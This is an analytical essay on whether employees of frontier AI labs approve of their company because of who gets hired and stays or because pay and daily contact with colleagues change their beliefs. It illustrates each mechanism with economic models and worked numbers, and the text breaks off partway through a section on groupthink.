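# Do AI lab employees believe in their company because of who joins, or because joining changes them?

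## Stating the belief and the two explanations

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Many people who work at these companies say that their employer is net positive, meaning that the world is better off overall with the company than without it. Critics reply that these companies are speeding up a technology that nobody yet knows how to make safe. Employees see more of the company than critics do, but they also have more to gain from thinking well of it, so it is hard to know how much weight to give their opinion.

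Part of the answer depends on how employees came to believe in their company. Perhaps people who already approved of the company chose to join it, and stayed. Or perhaps the job changed their minds, through the money or daily life among colleagues who approve.

### What staff own, and why outsiders ask them

Staff at frontier labs usually receive a salary and a stake in the company. The stake may be options, which are rights to buy shares later at a price fixed in advance, or restricted stock units, which turn into shares once the employee has met certain conditions, typically a period of service. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, put Anthropic's staff costs above $100,000 per person per month. When the company listed on the stock market in November 2026 at $83 a share, employees' options and stock units covered about 2.8 billion shares.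 EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) divided their value by roughly 5,300 employees and arrived at a mean of $43.9 million each. That figure does not subtract what option holders must pay for their shares, and the largest stakes pull it upwards. At least 400 early hires will be worth $100 million or more, according to Fore (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, so a recent recruit may hold far less than the mean.

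Employees had already turned some of this wealth into cash before the listing. By June 2026, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had sold about $14 billion of shares (Wilson 2026, *AI liquidity*). In a later sale, OpenAI let current and former employees sell about $7 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $852 billion (李, *IPO前再套现*). Former employees who speak up for a lab may therefore still gain from its success.

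Outsiders care what staff think partly because staff can see things others can't. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, says insiders may have access to stronger models and more information. Staff also have power. In autumn 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he regained control after employees threatened to leave.

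At Anthropic, some of that power will take a legal form. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public, provides for a special class of stock that gives employees a vote on a limited set of matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) describes these as tie-breaker votes on some corporate issues. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest and choose most of the company's directors. The employees' special shares carry no economic rights, but employees who vote them also own shares that do. If that ownership has shaped their opinion of the company, their vote is a weaker check on the company than it appears.

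### Three claims about benefit

People who discuss whether a lab does good often conflate three claims: that the company is net positive (the company claim), that the speaker's own work there does good (the job claim), and that the company is better than whichever would otherwise take its place (the replacement claim). An employee can consistently hold any one of these and reject the others.

The company claim is the broadest because it covers all of the company's effects. Among the benefits, 80,000 Hours lists safety research on the newest systems, lobbying for useful rules, and setting an example for other labs. Anthropic's 2023 policy of tying precautions to its models' capabilities, for instance, seems to have led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own policies. However, most jobs at a frontier lab help it build powerful systems sooner, which leaves everyone less time to prepare.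 Anthropic's charter commits it to "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", but a company could sincerely hold to that purpose and still do harm on balance.

The job claim can be true even if the company claim is false. 80,000 Hours thinks that some roles in security, or in research on making models behave as intended, reduce risk even at a company that increases it overall. It would not say the same of a job in communications, whose value depends on whether the company deserves the help. So for a salesperson, the job claim depends almost entirely on the company claim, while a security engineer can believe the job claim and be agnostic about the company claim.

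The job claim also has to account for substitutes, since somebody else would probably fill the post. Some applicants are reassured that, if the work is slightly harmful, it would have happened anyway. 80,000 Hours finds this argument weak because the company offers the job to the person it expects to do it best. The person who accepts therefore probably does more of the work, harmful or not, than the runner-up would have done.

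A version of the replacement claim appears in a comment under a written debate on the ethics of such jobs, by Ben and Lawrence, in *Debate*. If safety-minded people refuse to help the most careful company, the commenter argued, a less careful one will lead. It is easy to slide from there to the company claim, but a further premise is missing, namely that the place would not have stayed empty. Some invented numbers show how much depends on it. Suppose we count only the risk of catastrophe, and suppose the risk is 10 per cent with the company in the race, 12 per cent with its likely replacement there instead, and 8 per cent with nobody in that place. The company is then better than its replacement. But if p is the probability that a replacement would appear, the risk in a world without the company is

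12p + 8(1 − p) = 8 + 4p per cent,

which exceeds 10 only when p is above one half. Below that, the replacement claim is true and the company claim is false.

People can estimate p in good faith and still be badly wrong. The commenter's precedent was the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build one first, but Germany, as the commenter acknowledged, turned out to be nowhere close. The commenter would still have joined, given what the scientists knew at the time, and joining may well have been the right decision even though the scientists' estimate was wrong.

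A vague question to lab staff will therefore get an ambiguous answer. Someone who says "I think it's good that I'm here" is asserting only the job claim. A recruit might also arrive believing only the job claim and, two years later, believe the company claim as well. An interviewer who asked both times whether the work was "good for the world" would record no change.

### Who joins, who leaves, and what the job does

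In a 2026 exchange on an online forum, a person considering a job at Anthropic named three causes that could lead people in one organisation to think alike: who had wanted to work there, discussion with colleagues, and steady pressure from each person's desire to keep their income. If acquaintances found the writer's views surprisingly close to Anthropic's after a year there, the writer expected the first two causes to be mostly responsible. The writer considered discussion common and broadly good, and income pressure the harmful one. The writer thought most people should assume they are susceptible to that pressure, but that the writer's own record of independence offered some protection.

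A critic replied that people who believe they are special and can resist groupthink are often wrong. More persuasively, the critic argued that if existing staff joined because they approved of the company, or came to approve of it because of money, what they tell newcomers will be slanted in its favor. A newcomer who is indifferent to money can still absorb opinions that colleagues formed because of it. The critic added that staff increasingly rely on AI systems to do their thinking and may repeat a model's output as their own opinion.

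The terms in this report largely follow this exchange, with one addition. Entry selection is the difference between staff and outsiders that arises from who applies, who gets an offer and who accepts it. Belief change is a change in a person's view after the job, or the prospect of it, began to influence them. Its two main sources are pay and immersion. Pay-driven change comes from what a person stands to gain, not from evidence. Immersion is daily contact with colleagues, company documents and company aims. It can pass on evidence, bias or both, so the forum writer could reasonably call it broadly good and the critic could reasonably distrust it. 80,000 Hours also recognizes that colleagues may change your mind with good arguments, or that you may come to take the risks less seriously simply because the people around you do.

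Selective leaving is the addition to the forum writer's list. If employees with certain views leave more often, the remaining staff can come to differ from the people the company hired. In spring 2024 several senior safety staff left OpenAI, citing a lack of support for their work. If they thought worse of the company than the colleagues who stayed, their departure raised the average opinion inside without changing anyone's mind. An earlier group left OpenAI in 2021 after differences over safety and founded Anthropic. Those resignations were selective leaving at OpenAI and entry selection at Anthropic. Pay can work against selective leaving. Shares that reward long service keep some people in jobs they think they should have left ("golden handcuffs"), and doubters who stay for that reason make the workforce less uniform.

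*Jay Bailey's Shortform* gives a reason to include the period before anyone starts work in belief change. Bailey was considering a safety job at Google DeepMind and believed that the money meant little to him. As a precaution, he promised several people that he would donate everything the job paid beyond what he could earn in a less lucrative one. His interest in the job dropped almost at once. He had no offer, he lived well below his means, and he had not noticed the attraction of the salary until it was gone. This is one man's introspection, and it shows a change in his interest in the job, not in his opinion of the company. One reader suggested that he might simply have been recoiling from giving away a large sum. But if the prospect of pay can also improve an applicant's opinion of the employer, then researchers who survey recruits on their first day will attribute to entry selection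 some approval that pay had already produced.

Both explanations can be true, and hardly anyone in these discussions thinks that only one is. People disagree about how much each one contributes. Charlie Guthmann, who founded a student club for effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), wrote in a 2026 comment that the selection of who ends up at Anthropic is "arguably bigger than the value drift inside of it", but he gave no figures. 80,000 Hours warns job-seekers that lab employees are mostly honest but "selected for their belief in the company's decisions". In the same guide, it advises people who join a lab to keep friends outside it, in case their own views drift.

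How much each process contributes matters because it affects what a listener can infer from an employee's approval of the company. If the employee already approved before joining, neither their shares nor anything they learned inside the company caused that approval. If their approval grew after they joined, it may reflect inside knowledge, but it may equally reflect their colleagues' attitudes.

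It will not always be possible, even in principle, to separate the effect of entry selection from that of immersion. A newcomer might think it 60 per cent likely that the company is net positive, join a team whose members put it at 80 per cent, and move to 70 per cent after a year. Immersion produced that ten-point rise. But if the team was at 80 per cent because the company had hired people who already thought so, the opinion that immersion passed on came from entry selection. This is the forum critic's objection in numerical form, and it means that a small bias in hiring can show up later as belief change in people who arrived without that bias.

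### Belief and public statement

The discussion so far has assumed that staff believe what they say. Testimony is a statement of belief that a person offers to others as a reason to share it, but the person may not hold that belief. An employee may defend the company out of loyalty to colleagues, or keep quiet about doubts out of caution. Such an employee may not have a favourable belief for either explanation to account for.

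Some of the pressure on what employees say has been contractual. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreements existed. It stopped after a public outcry. A former employee's silence during those years was poor evidence that they were content with the company. Milder influences are more common and harder to assess. When the philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced his move to Anthropic in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he disclosed that he had shown the post to the company's communications staff before publishing it, but stressed that he spoke only for himself. Readers cannot tell whether the review changed the post.

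Insincerity should not be confused with self-deception. In the debate mentioned above, Lawrence argued that many lab employees trick themselves into thinking that they have a good ethical reason to be there. If he is right about them, they are sincere: they believe what they say, and the trouble lies in how they came to believe it. (The debate is itself a reminder that an argument need not express a belief, since the two authors took sides at random and warned that these were not necessarily their real positions.)

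Some social pressure also discourages employees from praising their company. An employee whose friends disapprove of the labs may understate his enthusiasm around them and overstate it at work. Pay can affect what employees believe or only what they are willing to say. An anonymous questionnaire would remove much of its influence on what they say, but would not change its influence on what they believe.

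## Estimating how much agreement sorting alone produces

If nobody at a frontier lab ever changed their mind about the company and everybody said what they thought, staff would still approve of it more than outsiders do, because people who approve are more likely to apply, get an offer, accept it and stay. If this sorting could produce all the approval that staff express, we would not need to assume that pay or immersion had changed anyone's mind, although either might have. If sorting would produce much less, something else must account for the rest.

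People who worry about the influence of money can easily overlook sorting, because they tend to look for changes in individuals' views. *Unconscious Economics*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, lists three ways incentives work. People may pursue a reward deliberately, the reward may reinforce some of their habits without their noticing, or it may favour people whose habits already fit. For example, when a video site pays by the view, makers who naturally write sensational titles gain money and influence, and such titles spread even if no maker changes style. A reader of the post added that many people think they could escape incentives by being good enough, when the system would produce the same outcome without anyone consciously giving in. Similarly, even if employees of a highly paid lab are right that the money hasn't changed their minds, it may have helped produce a workforce whose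 views suit the company by influencing who works there.

### Applying

A simple model puts numbers on the decision to apply. The numbers are an illustration and do not describe any real company. Give everyone who could do the job a score for their view of the company, where any score above zero means that they think it net positive. Let the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that about two-thirds of people lie between −1 and 1. People apply if their score is above a threshold t, and for the moment everyone who applies gets in and stays. The share who join is 1 − Φ(t), where Φ(t) is the proportion of the curve that lies below t, and the joiners' mean view is

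φ(t) / (1 − Φ(t)),

where φ(t) is the height of the curve at t.

With a threshold of 0.5, 31 per cent of people would join. All of them see the company positively, and their mean view is 1.14. A survey of this workforce would show complete agreement, even though the wider population is evenly split and nobody has changed anyone's mind.

If the company raises its pay, people who weigh pay against their opinion of the company will join with a lower opinion of it than before, so the threshold falls. At a threshold of −1, 84 per cent of people would join, only 59 per cent of the joiners would rate the company positively, and the joiners' mean view would be 0.29.

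| Threshold | People who would join | Joiners who rate the company positive | Joiners' mean view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 100% | 1.14 |
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 0.80 |
| −0.5 | 69% | 72% | 0.51 |
| −1 | 84% | 59% | 0.29 |

Higher pay can therefore weaken selection on belief. If pay affected only who joined, well-paid staff would have views closer to those of outsiders than badly paid staff do, even though people usually suspect that high pay might have bought employees' approval. Near-unanimous approval at a lab that paid very well and hired without regard to belief would be hard to explain by sorting, and belief change would be the better explanation.

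In practice the threshold for joining isn't sharp, since people also join for the research, the colleagues or the city. Suppose these other attractions vary from person to person as much as views of the company do, and are unrelated to those views. If the 31 per cent who are most inclined to join do so, their mean view is 0.81 rather than 1.14, and about 85 per cent of them view the company positively, even though the population is evenly split and belief accounts for only half of the variation in people's inclination to join.

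The result also depends on the average view among people qualified for these jobs. If that average were already 1, 86 per cent of joiners would approve even with the threshold at −1. To estimate entry selection at a real lab, researchers would have to compare its staff with people who could plausibly have worked there, and the general public is a poor substitute.

How far high pay lowers the threshold depends on what people could earn elsewhere. Besley and Ghatak, in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, model an economy in which some workers care about an employer's mission, meaning whatever makes them value its success beyond the money. Workers choose how much effort to make, and more effort makes success more likely. A worker's best choice is

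e = b + θ,

where e is effort, b is the bonus for success and θ is the value that the worker places on success for its own sake. One unit of θ does the work of one unit of b, so an employer can get the same effort from a believer for less money. The two economists then let workers and employers pair off freely. Every stable arrangement puts workers with employers who share their mission, because a matched pair creates more value than a mismatched one and can therefore outbid it. No worker's motivation changes at any point, since the model treats θ as fixed. Nor does the employer have to be a charity: Besley and Ghatak give the cosmetics company Body Shop as an example of a business where such sorting can matter.

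Believers can still be expensive to hire when profit-seeking employers are short of workers. A believer can threaten to go and work for one, and the mission-driven employer may then have to pay the outside bonus minus θ. If θ is 0.2 and the outside bonus rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the bonus the mission-driven employer must pay rises by three-quarters, from 0.4 to 0.7, but it employs the same people with the same motivation. High pay at a frontier lab is therefore only weak evidence that the lab has lowered its threshold. A researcher who could earn as much at a rival has no financial reason to prefer either company, and may well choose between them on belief. High pay does lower the threshold for people whose alternative is a university post at a fraction of the salary.

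A large enough difference in efficiency between employers can stop workers from sorting by motivation. *Competition and Screening with Skilled and Motivated Workers* models a mission-driven firm and a profit-driven firm competing for one worker. If their efficiency differs only moderately, motivated workers go to the mission-driven firm and unmotivated ones to the profit-driven firm, whatever their ability. If the difference is large, the more efficient firm hires the worker regardless of motivation. The more frontier labs can outbid universities and nonprofits for the same people, the more mixed their recruits' views should be.

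The threshold model also assumes that pay influences everyone equally. Some people who expect a lab to contribute to a catastrophe would refuse to work there at any salary. If everyone with a score below −0.5 refused, no pay rise could bring the proportion of joiners who approve below 72 per cent, because higher pay would add only the indifferent and the mildly doubtful. Paying people partly in shares attracts applicants who are confident of the company's commercial success, since they value the shares more, but some of them may think that its success would be bad for the world.

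### Getting an offer

A change in who applies to an organization does not always change who works there. Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020), in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, ran an experiment during a national recruitment drive for a new health care job in Zambia. They tested whether advertising career benefits would attract talented people at the expense of prosocial ones, that is, people motivated to help others. Bandiera told the American Economic Association that an official had wanted to attract more talented workers.

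The career offer did attract less prosocial applicants, so the worry was justified at the application stage. But Ashraf and colleagues found that the trade-off between talent and prosociality existed only at low levels of talent, so selecting for talent removed the less prosocial applicants without a test for prosociality. The additional applicants who were good enough to get the job were more talented and just as prosocial, and they did the job better. Child malnutrition in the areas they served fell by 25 per cent.

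The experiment shows that the mix of staff can differ greatly from the mix of applicants, so the table above describes a company's workforce only if the company hires without regard to belief or anything correlated with it. The experiment doesn't show what would happen at a frontier lab, because wanting to help others is different from believing that one's employer is good for the world, and a career in a public health service is a much smaller reward than shares worth millions.

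A company that screens for belief can completely undo the effect of high pay. At the threshold of −1, 84 per cent of people would apply, but the company might have places for only 5 per cent of the population. If it chooses by a skill that is unrelated to belief, 59 per cent of its recruits approve, the same share as among applicants. If it chooses the applicants who approve most, every recruit scores above 1.64 and their mean score is 2.06. Those recruits would have applied for lower pay too, so high pay is not why this workforce is so favourable. But high pay does help an employer that wants both skill and approval, because with more applicants it can insist on both and still fill its posts.

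An employer may screen for agreement without caring about loyalty or wanting to silence critics. The economist Eric Van den Steen's *On the Origin of Shared Beliefs (and Corporate Culture)* (working paper 2005, final journal version 2010) explains how ordinary management can make a company's beliefs more uniform as a by-product. Van den Steen assumes that people hold different beliefs about what works and that a company's performance depends on its employees making correct decisions. A manager expects employees who share the manager's beliefs to decide correctly and those who don't to make mistakes, so the manager screens for agreement. Applicants judge future colleagues the same way and join companies whose people they expect to decide well. Once they work together, they see the same projects succeed or fail, which brings their beliefs closer still.

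Screening and shared learning partly substitute for each other. A manager who expects new hires to come to agree within a year has less reason to reject applicants who disagree now. If managers hire only people who already agree, there is little disagreement left for shared learning to reduce. Two labs could therefore be equally unanimous, one because it hired selectively and the other because its staff learned together, which makes it hard to infer the cause of agreement from a uniform workforce.

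Van den Steen expects beliefs to be most uniform in older, successful companies whose employees make important decisions and, within a company, among its more important employees. Frontier labs are young, but they are successful and their researchers make important decisions. Journalists and legislators hear most often from senior staff, so if the theory applies, the public hears mainly from the employees among whom sorting and shared learning have produced the most agreement. The theory also implies that managers should be more selective about early hires, because early beliefs persist. This may be relevant to Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI over safety and so had a particular reason to look for people who agreed with them.

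Van den Steen's argument concerns beliefs about which decisions are right. In principle, a company could screen applicants for those beliefs while ignoring whether they think the company is net positive. In practice, the two are hard to separate at a lab whose strategy rests on the idea that a careful company should be among the leaders, because an applicant who rejects that idea is likely to reject both the strategy and the claim that the company does good.

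Shared beliefs reduce conflicts between what managers want and what employees do, but Van den Steen finds that companies on average invest too much in uniformity from an outsider's perspective. This is because managers who are sure of their beliefs see an employee's agreement as a sign of good judgement, while an outsider recognizes that the managers may be wrong.

### Accepting

In the threshold model, joiners think better of the company than the average person does, but they are not necessarily wrong. If the company's true value were 1.14, joiners at a threshold of 0.5 would be right on average, and the rest of the population would be too pessimistic. But there is a reason to expect people to be too optimistic about the option they accept, even when pay doesn't affect their choice.

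In *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, Van den Steen (2004) considers rational people with differing priors, meaning they disagree before seeing any evidence. Each person picks the option they think most likely to succeed. People overrate some options and underrate others, and they are more likely to choose the ones they overrate. On average, therefore, they expect too much of whatever they choose, even if they aren't vain, greedy or careless.

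*Optimizer's curse*, an entry in an online reference on effective altruism, repeats a numerical example from the paper that named the problem. Someone evaluates three options that all have a true value of zero. The estimates are right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors whose standard deviation is 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a person who chooses that option and believes its estimate will be disappointed by 0.85 on average.

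Suppose people choose between jobs at a frontier lab, a university and a charity, all equally good for the world, and everyone takes the job they think does the most good. Those who go to the lab overrate it by 0.85 standard deviations on average. Those who go elsewhere must underrate it by about 0.42 on average, because the errors of the whole population average out to zero. Lab staff and outsiders would then be about 1.27 standard deviations apart in their opinions of the lab, even though neither group was paid to hold its opinion or had better information. People who considered working at a lab and decided against it are also a selected group, and selection will have tilted their errors the other way, so critics' opinions call for caution too.

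Experiments suggest that real people make this mistake. In *Good Choice, Bad Judgment*, Tong, Feiler and Ivantsova report four studies of students and managers. Tuck School of Business' *Curb Your Enthusiasm* describes one in which participants looked at listings of recently sold houses, picked the one they thought had fetched the highest price, and estimated that price. Their estimates were significantly too high compared with those of people who were each assigned a single house at random. In a later experiment, participants overestimated the price of the house they would eventually choose even before they had chosen it, which suggests that they weren't just trying to justify their choice.

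The overestimation was worse when the true values of the options were close together, when people were more uncertain about those values, and when there were many options. A strong machine-learning researcher choosing between employers may well face all three conditions. House prices are also much easier to check than a company's total effect on the world, so lab employees have less chance to discover they were wrong.

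The effect is weaker when people choose a lab for other reasons. Someone who takes a job there purely for the salary did not choose the lab for the good it does, and so has no particular tendency to overrate that good. High pay can therefore reduce this kind of overoptimism, for the same reason that it lowers the threshold.

This kind of overoptimism disappears if people share a common prior and discount their estimates properly. Suppose everyone agrees that employers' true values vary around an average with a standard deviation of 1, and that the errors in their own estimates also have a standard deviation of 1. Half the variance in their estimates is then error, so they should move each estimate halfway back towards the average. A lab that looks two units better than the average employer should count as one unit better. Someone who does this and then picks the best option will, on average,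 estimate its value correctly. In the example where every option has a true value of zero, the correct discount removes all the apparent differences. Statisticians make this correction with hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates how much true values vary across a group of options and pulls each estimate towards the group's average by the appropriate amount. Two papers, one in 2006 and one in 2007, applied this method to the problem, according to a post on a statistics blog, *The optimizer’s curse* (2026).

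The correction is much harder to make for frontier labs. There are no earlier labs whose net effect on the world is known, so people have no agreed average to discount towards. Each person will instead discount towards a figure that reflects their prior view of whether such companies usually help. Two people may therefore follow the rules of probability perfectly and still disagree, as Van den Steen describes.

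Applicants can also go wrong by learning from a filtered sample. *Investment Strategy and Selection Bias* (Jehiel, 2018) gives the example of investors deciding whether to open a business. Half of all possible businesses are lucrative and half are poor. To any investor, a lucrative business is equally likely to look good or medium, and a poor one is equally likely to look bad or medium. Investors notice different features, so a business that looks good to its owner may look medium to somebody else. Opening a business is worthwhile only if it looks good, because one that looks medium is as likely to be poor as lucrative, and its average return does not cover the cost.

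Suppose the existing investors all follow that rule. Then every business that opens makes money. A newcomer with a medium prospect looks at existing businesses that also seem medium, sees that they all make money, and goes ahead. The newcomer forgets that each of those businesses looked good to the person who opened it. The newcomer would not make this mistake if everyone noticed the same features, or if the businesses that nobody opened were also visible. Jehiel also finds that the more rational the other investors are, the more overoptimistic such newcomers become.

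Someone lukewarm about a lab who asks its employees whether they were right to join is in a similar position to Jehiel's investors. The employees all had some reason to join, which the applicant may not share, and people who considered the lab and turned it down are harder to find. If the employees chose carefully, their satisfaction may be well founded and still be a bad guide for someone with weaker reasons. But the investors can see what each business earned, while nobody can yet observe whether a lab is net positive, so the applicant hears only opinions about how things have turned out.

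### Staying

Selective leaving can raise approval by itself. Suppose, again as an illustration, that 70 of every 100 recruits think the company is net positive and 30 doubt it, and that 10 per cent of the approvers and 25 per cent of the doubters leave each year. After three years, about 51 approvers and 13 doubters remain, so approval has risen from 70 to 80 per cent without anyone changing their mind. The ratio of approvers to doubters grows each year by a factor of 0.90/0.75, or 1.2.

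How much selective leaving raises approval depends on how fast the company grows. If headcount stays constant and the company replaces leavers with similar recruits, approval eventually settles at about 85 per cent. If headcount doubles every year, approval settles at about 73 per cent, because most staff joined recently and few of the doubters among them have had time to leave. In a fast-growing lab, selective leaving therefore probably explains little of the approval among staff as a whole, but it may explain much of it among the longest-serving staff.

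Pay can weaken selection here too. If doubters stayed for pay they would lose by resigning, and so left no more often than approvers, approval in the example would stay at 70 per cent. Once employees can sell their shares, pay may instead strengthen selection, since a doubter who has become rich can afford to resign. But an enthusiast who wants to start a company can also afford to leave, and if enthusiasts leave more often than doubters, average approval falls.

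Promotion can also change which opinions carry weight inside a company. In a second example from *Unconscious Economics*, an employer pays its salespeople on commission, and the more ruthless ones sell more and gain influence. When they later help set policy, they choose what they sincerely think is most sensible, but their character affects that judgment. If a lab tends to promote people who are comfortable with its strategy, opinion at the top can become more favourable in the same way, without anyone changing their mind.

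Experience may be slow to correct the excess optimism with which people arrive, for reasons given in two further papers by the same economist. *Skill or Luck?* (Van den Steen, 2002) shows that rational people with differing priors tend to credit their successes to skill and blame their failures on bad luck more than an outsider would, which hinders learning. *Overconfidence by Bayesian-Rational Agents* (Van den Steen, 2011) adds that such people also overestimate how precise their estimates are, and that this tends to get worse as they get more data. An employee who trusted a lab's precautions from the start may see a safe release as proof that they work, and blame a harmful one on pressure from competitors. If a five-year veteran is as enthusiastic as a new recruit, it doesn't follow that five years of inside knowledge have confirmed the recruit's opinion.

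When people change their minds about a lab after joining, selective leaving can hide some of the change. Suppose 100 people join a lab, and after a year 20 think better of it and 20 think worse. If half of those who think worse resign and everyone else stays, the remaining 90 include 20 whose opinion rose and 10 whose opinion fell. A researcher who surveyed only those 90 would conclude that working at the lab improved opinions twice as often as it worsened them, when it did both equally often. To measure the change correctly, the researcher would also have to survey the 10 who left.

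## Working out how pay and immersion could change a belief

A survey that included former employees would show how many people changed their minds after joining, but not why. A job can change a belief in three ways. A stake in the company can make a favourable belief more comfortable to hold, colleagues can pass on their arguments and attitudes, and the company's conduct can give employees evidence. One way to judge whether a change deserves trust is to ask whether its cause would have been present even if the company were doing harm. Shares vest on the same dates either way, so a belief that grew because of them is biased by definition, even if it is true.

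### Comfort

In 1982 the economists George Akerlof and William Dickens published a model of workers in dangerous industries. According to a summary by FEE, a free-market education foundation, high wages draw people into a hazardous job. They then convince themselves that the job is safe, so they don't buy the safety equipment on offer. They adopt this belief to escape cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when a belief clashes with something they have chosen to do.

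The workers in the model are rational, in that they adopt a false belief only when it does them more good than harm. Suppose a worker has a 1 per cent chance of an accident that would cost him $50,000, and equipment that would prevent it costs $100. The equipment saves him $500 on average, so going without it leaves him an average of $400 worse off. If he must either acknowledge the danger or deny it completely, he will deny it when living with the fear would be worse than losing $400. *Wishful Thinking is Risky Thinking* (2023) cites Akerlof and Dickens for real cases of well-educated employees who worked with hazardous chemicals and badly underestimated the risks.

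Few people would recognise their own thinking in this description. Dickens (1986) accepts in *Crime and Punishment Again* that cognitive dissonance is an unconscious reaction, but argues that an unconscious decision can still take consequences into account.

An employee who suspects that a frontier lab makes a catastrophe more likely is in a similar position, except that a mistake harms the employee far less. Suppose that one person's decision to stay raises the chance of a catastrophe by one in a million, and that this person would give up $10 million to avoid it. Staying by mistake then costs them $10, and almost any unease is worse than that. *The Contributions of William T. Dickens* calls the model a major influence on *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, a book about a similar problem. One vote almost never decides an election, so voters can hold comforting false beliefs with almost no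 harm to themselves. Employees who also count everyone else's losses have a strong reason to get the answer right. If Akerlof and Dickens are right, selfish staff should deceive themselves more readily than altruistic staff about whether the company does more good than harm. Both should be more careful about what their shares are worth, since a mistake there would lose them money.

More pay does not always mean more self-deception in this kind of model. Dickens assumes that people feel uneasy only if the option they chose does not seem better than the alternative by a clear margin. For a lab employee, we could write the condition for feeling at ease as

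w − h ≥ d,

where w is the value of the extra pay, h is the weight the employee gives to the harm the company may do, and d is the margin. With w at 10, h at 7 and d at 5, the employee is uneasy and can fix this by lowering h to 5. If the company raises w to 12, the unease disappears and h can stay at 7. Dickens describes experiments in which adults told children not to play with an attractive toy, some under a severe threat and some under a mild one. Weeks later, with the threat withdrawn, the severely threatened children were more likely to play with it. The mild threat had apparently not been enough to explain the other children's obedience, so they had persuaded themselves that the toy wasn't much fun.

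An employee who can say "I'm here for the money" may likewise have little need to believe that the work is good. But this holds only if the money settles their doubts about doing the work. Someone who would be ashamed to get rich from harmful work may feel worse as their pay rises, and so have more reason to come to believe that the work is good.

Mayraz (2011), in *Priors and Desires*, drops the assumption that people choose what to believe. In this model a person's beliefs simply lean towards whatever would leave them better off. For two possibilities A and B,

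log[π(A)/π(B)] = log[p(A)/p(B)] + ψ[f(A) − f(B)],

where p is the probability the person would assign with nothing at stake, π is the probability they actually assign, f is how well off they would be in each case, and ψ measures their optimism. If ψ is zero, the stake has no effect. If ψ is negative, the person is a pessimist, and a larger stake makes them more convinced that things will go badly.

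A is the claim that the company is net positive, and B is the claim that it isn't. The table shows an optimist whose stake is just large enough to double the odds on A, then the same person with twice the stake, which multiplies the odds by four.

| Belief with nothing at stake | With the stake | With twice the stake |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 17% |
| 20% | 33% | 50% |
| 50% | 67% | 80% |
| 90% | 95% | 97% |

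The stake has the largest effect on people who are unsure, and it is easy to be unsure whether a frontier lab is net positive. Because f measures well-being, doubling someone's shares doesn't double their stake. A second $20 million improves most people's lives less than the first, so a recruit with few savings may be nearly as biased as a much richer colleague.

Applying the formula to shares is complicated because they pay out if the company succeeds commercially, which it could do while harming the world. If an employee would enjoy the money equally in both cases, f(A) equals f(B) and the shares have no effect on the belief. Most people would probably enjoy a fortune more if they thought it came from something good. Suppose that an employee's payoff is 3 if the shares make a fortune and the company is good, 1 if they make a fortune and the company is harmful, and 0 if they make nothing.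 Suppose also that a disinterested observer would consider all four combinations equally likely, and that each unit of payoff doubles the weight an optimist gives to an outcome. The employee then thinks it 75 per cent likely that the company is good. This rises to 80 per cent if the shares make a fortune and falls to 50 per cent if they make nothing, although neither event is evidence about whether the company does good. Mayraz gives a similar example of a manager who becomes more confident that a merger will succeed after learning that a promotion depends on it.

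Owning a stake can also strengthen a person's belief enough that they want a larger one. One of Mayraz's investors starts with an unbiased estimate and then buys a risky asset. If the estimate is a 60 per cent chance of success and ψ is 1, the investor puts in 20 per cent of their wealth. Owning the asset raises their confidence to 69 per cent, and they now want to put in 38 per cent. Lab employees may be doing something similar when they turn down a chance to sell shares because they have come to believe in the company since receiving them.

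In a laboratory experiment, Mayraz found that people's price forecasts depended on whether they would gain from a high or a low price. He still describes the model as surely too simple to be correct, and acknowledges that anyone who uses it must decide which beliefs a stake can distort.

The two models differ on who is at risk of bias. In Akerlof and Dickens's model, workers see clearly when a mistake would hurt them enough. In Mayraz's, the potential harm helps only if it prompts people to find out more. Altruistic employees are therefore somewhat protected in the first model but little in the second, since more information about a lab's total effect is hard to find. In Mayraz's model, the bias also disappears once an employee sells their shares, while Dickens assumes that a belief adopted for comfort carries over into later situations.

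### Colleagues

As the forum critic warned, colleagues can pass on a belief caused by money, even to someone with no financial stake. Suppose a team's members think the company is 80 per cent likely to be net positive, but would say 50 per cent if they owned no shares. A newcomer who starts at 50 per cent and gives the team's opinion as much weight as their own moves to 65 per cent. This would happen even if the newcomer refused shares, and they would not detect it by looking for signs of greed in their own thinking, because there are none.

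Colleagues can also mislead a newcomer even if they judge each argument fairly. Suppose there are six arguments for the company and six against, all sound and independent, and that each should double or halve the odds that the company is right. Over a year at work, a newcomer hears all six in favour but only three against. If they started at even odds, they would end at eight to one, or 89 per cent, while someone who had heard all twelve would still be at 50 per cent. The error grows if the newcomer counts an argument as new each time another colleague makes it.

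But a newcomer may also hear good arguments that outsiders don't know. A colleague may explain why a decision that looked reckless was the safer one, or describe a meeting in which managers gave up revenue to take a precaution. So some of what colleagues say depends on what the company has done, while some would be the same at a harmful company with equally loyal staff. People who spend their time among the company's critics also hear only a selection of the arguments.

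Bénabou, in *Groupthink*, shows how denial could spread among colleagues even if nobody argued for it. In his model, people working on a joint project receive the same bad news and can either accept it or ignore it. Each person's eventual payoff is

θ[αe + (1 − α)E],

where θ is the value of the project, e is 1 if the person carries on and 0 if they stop, E is the average of the same choice among their colleagues, and α is the weight of the person's own choice. People also suffer in advance from the prospect of a bad outcome.

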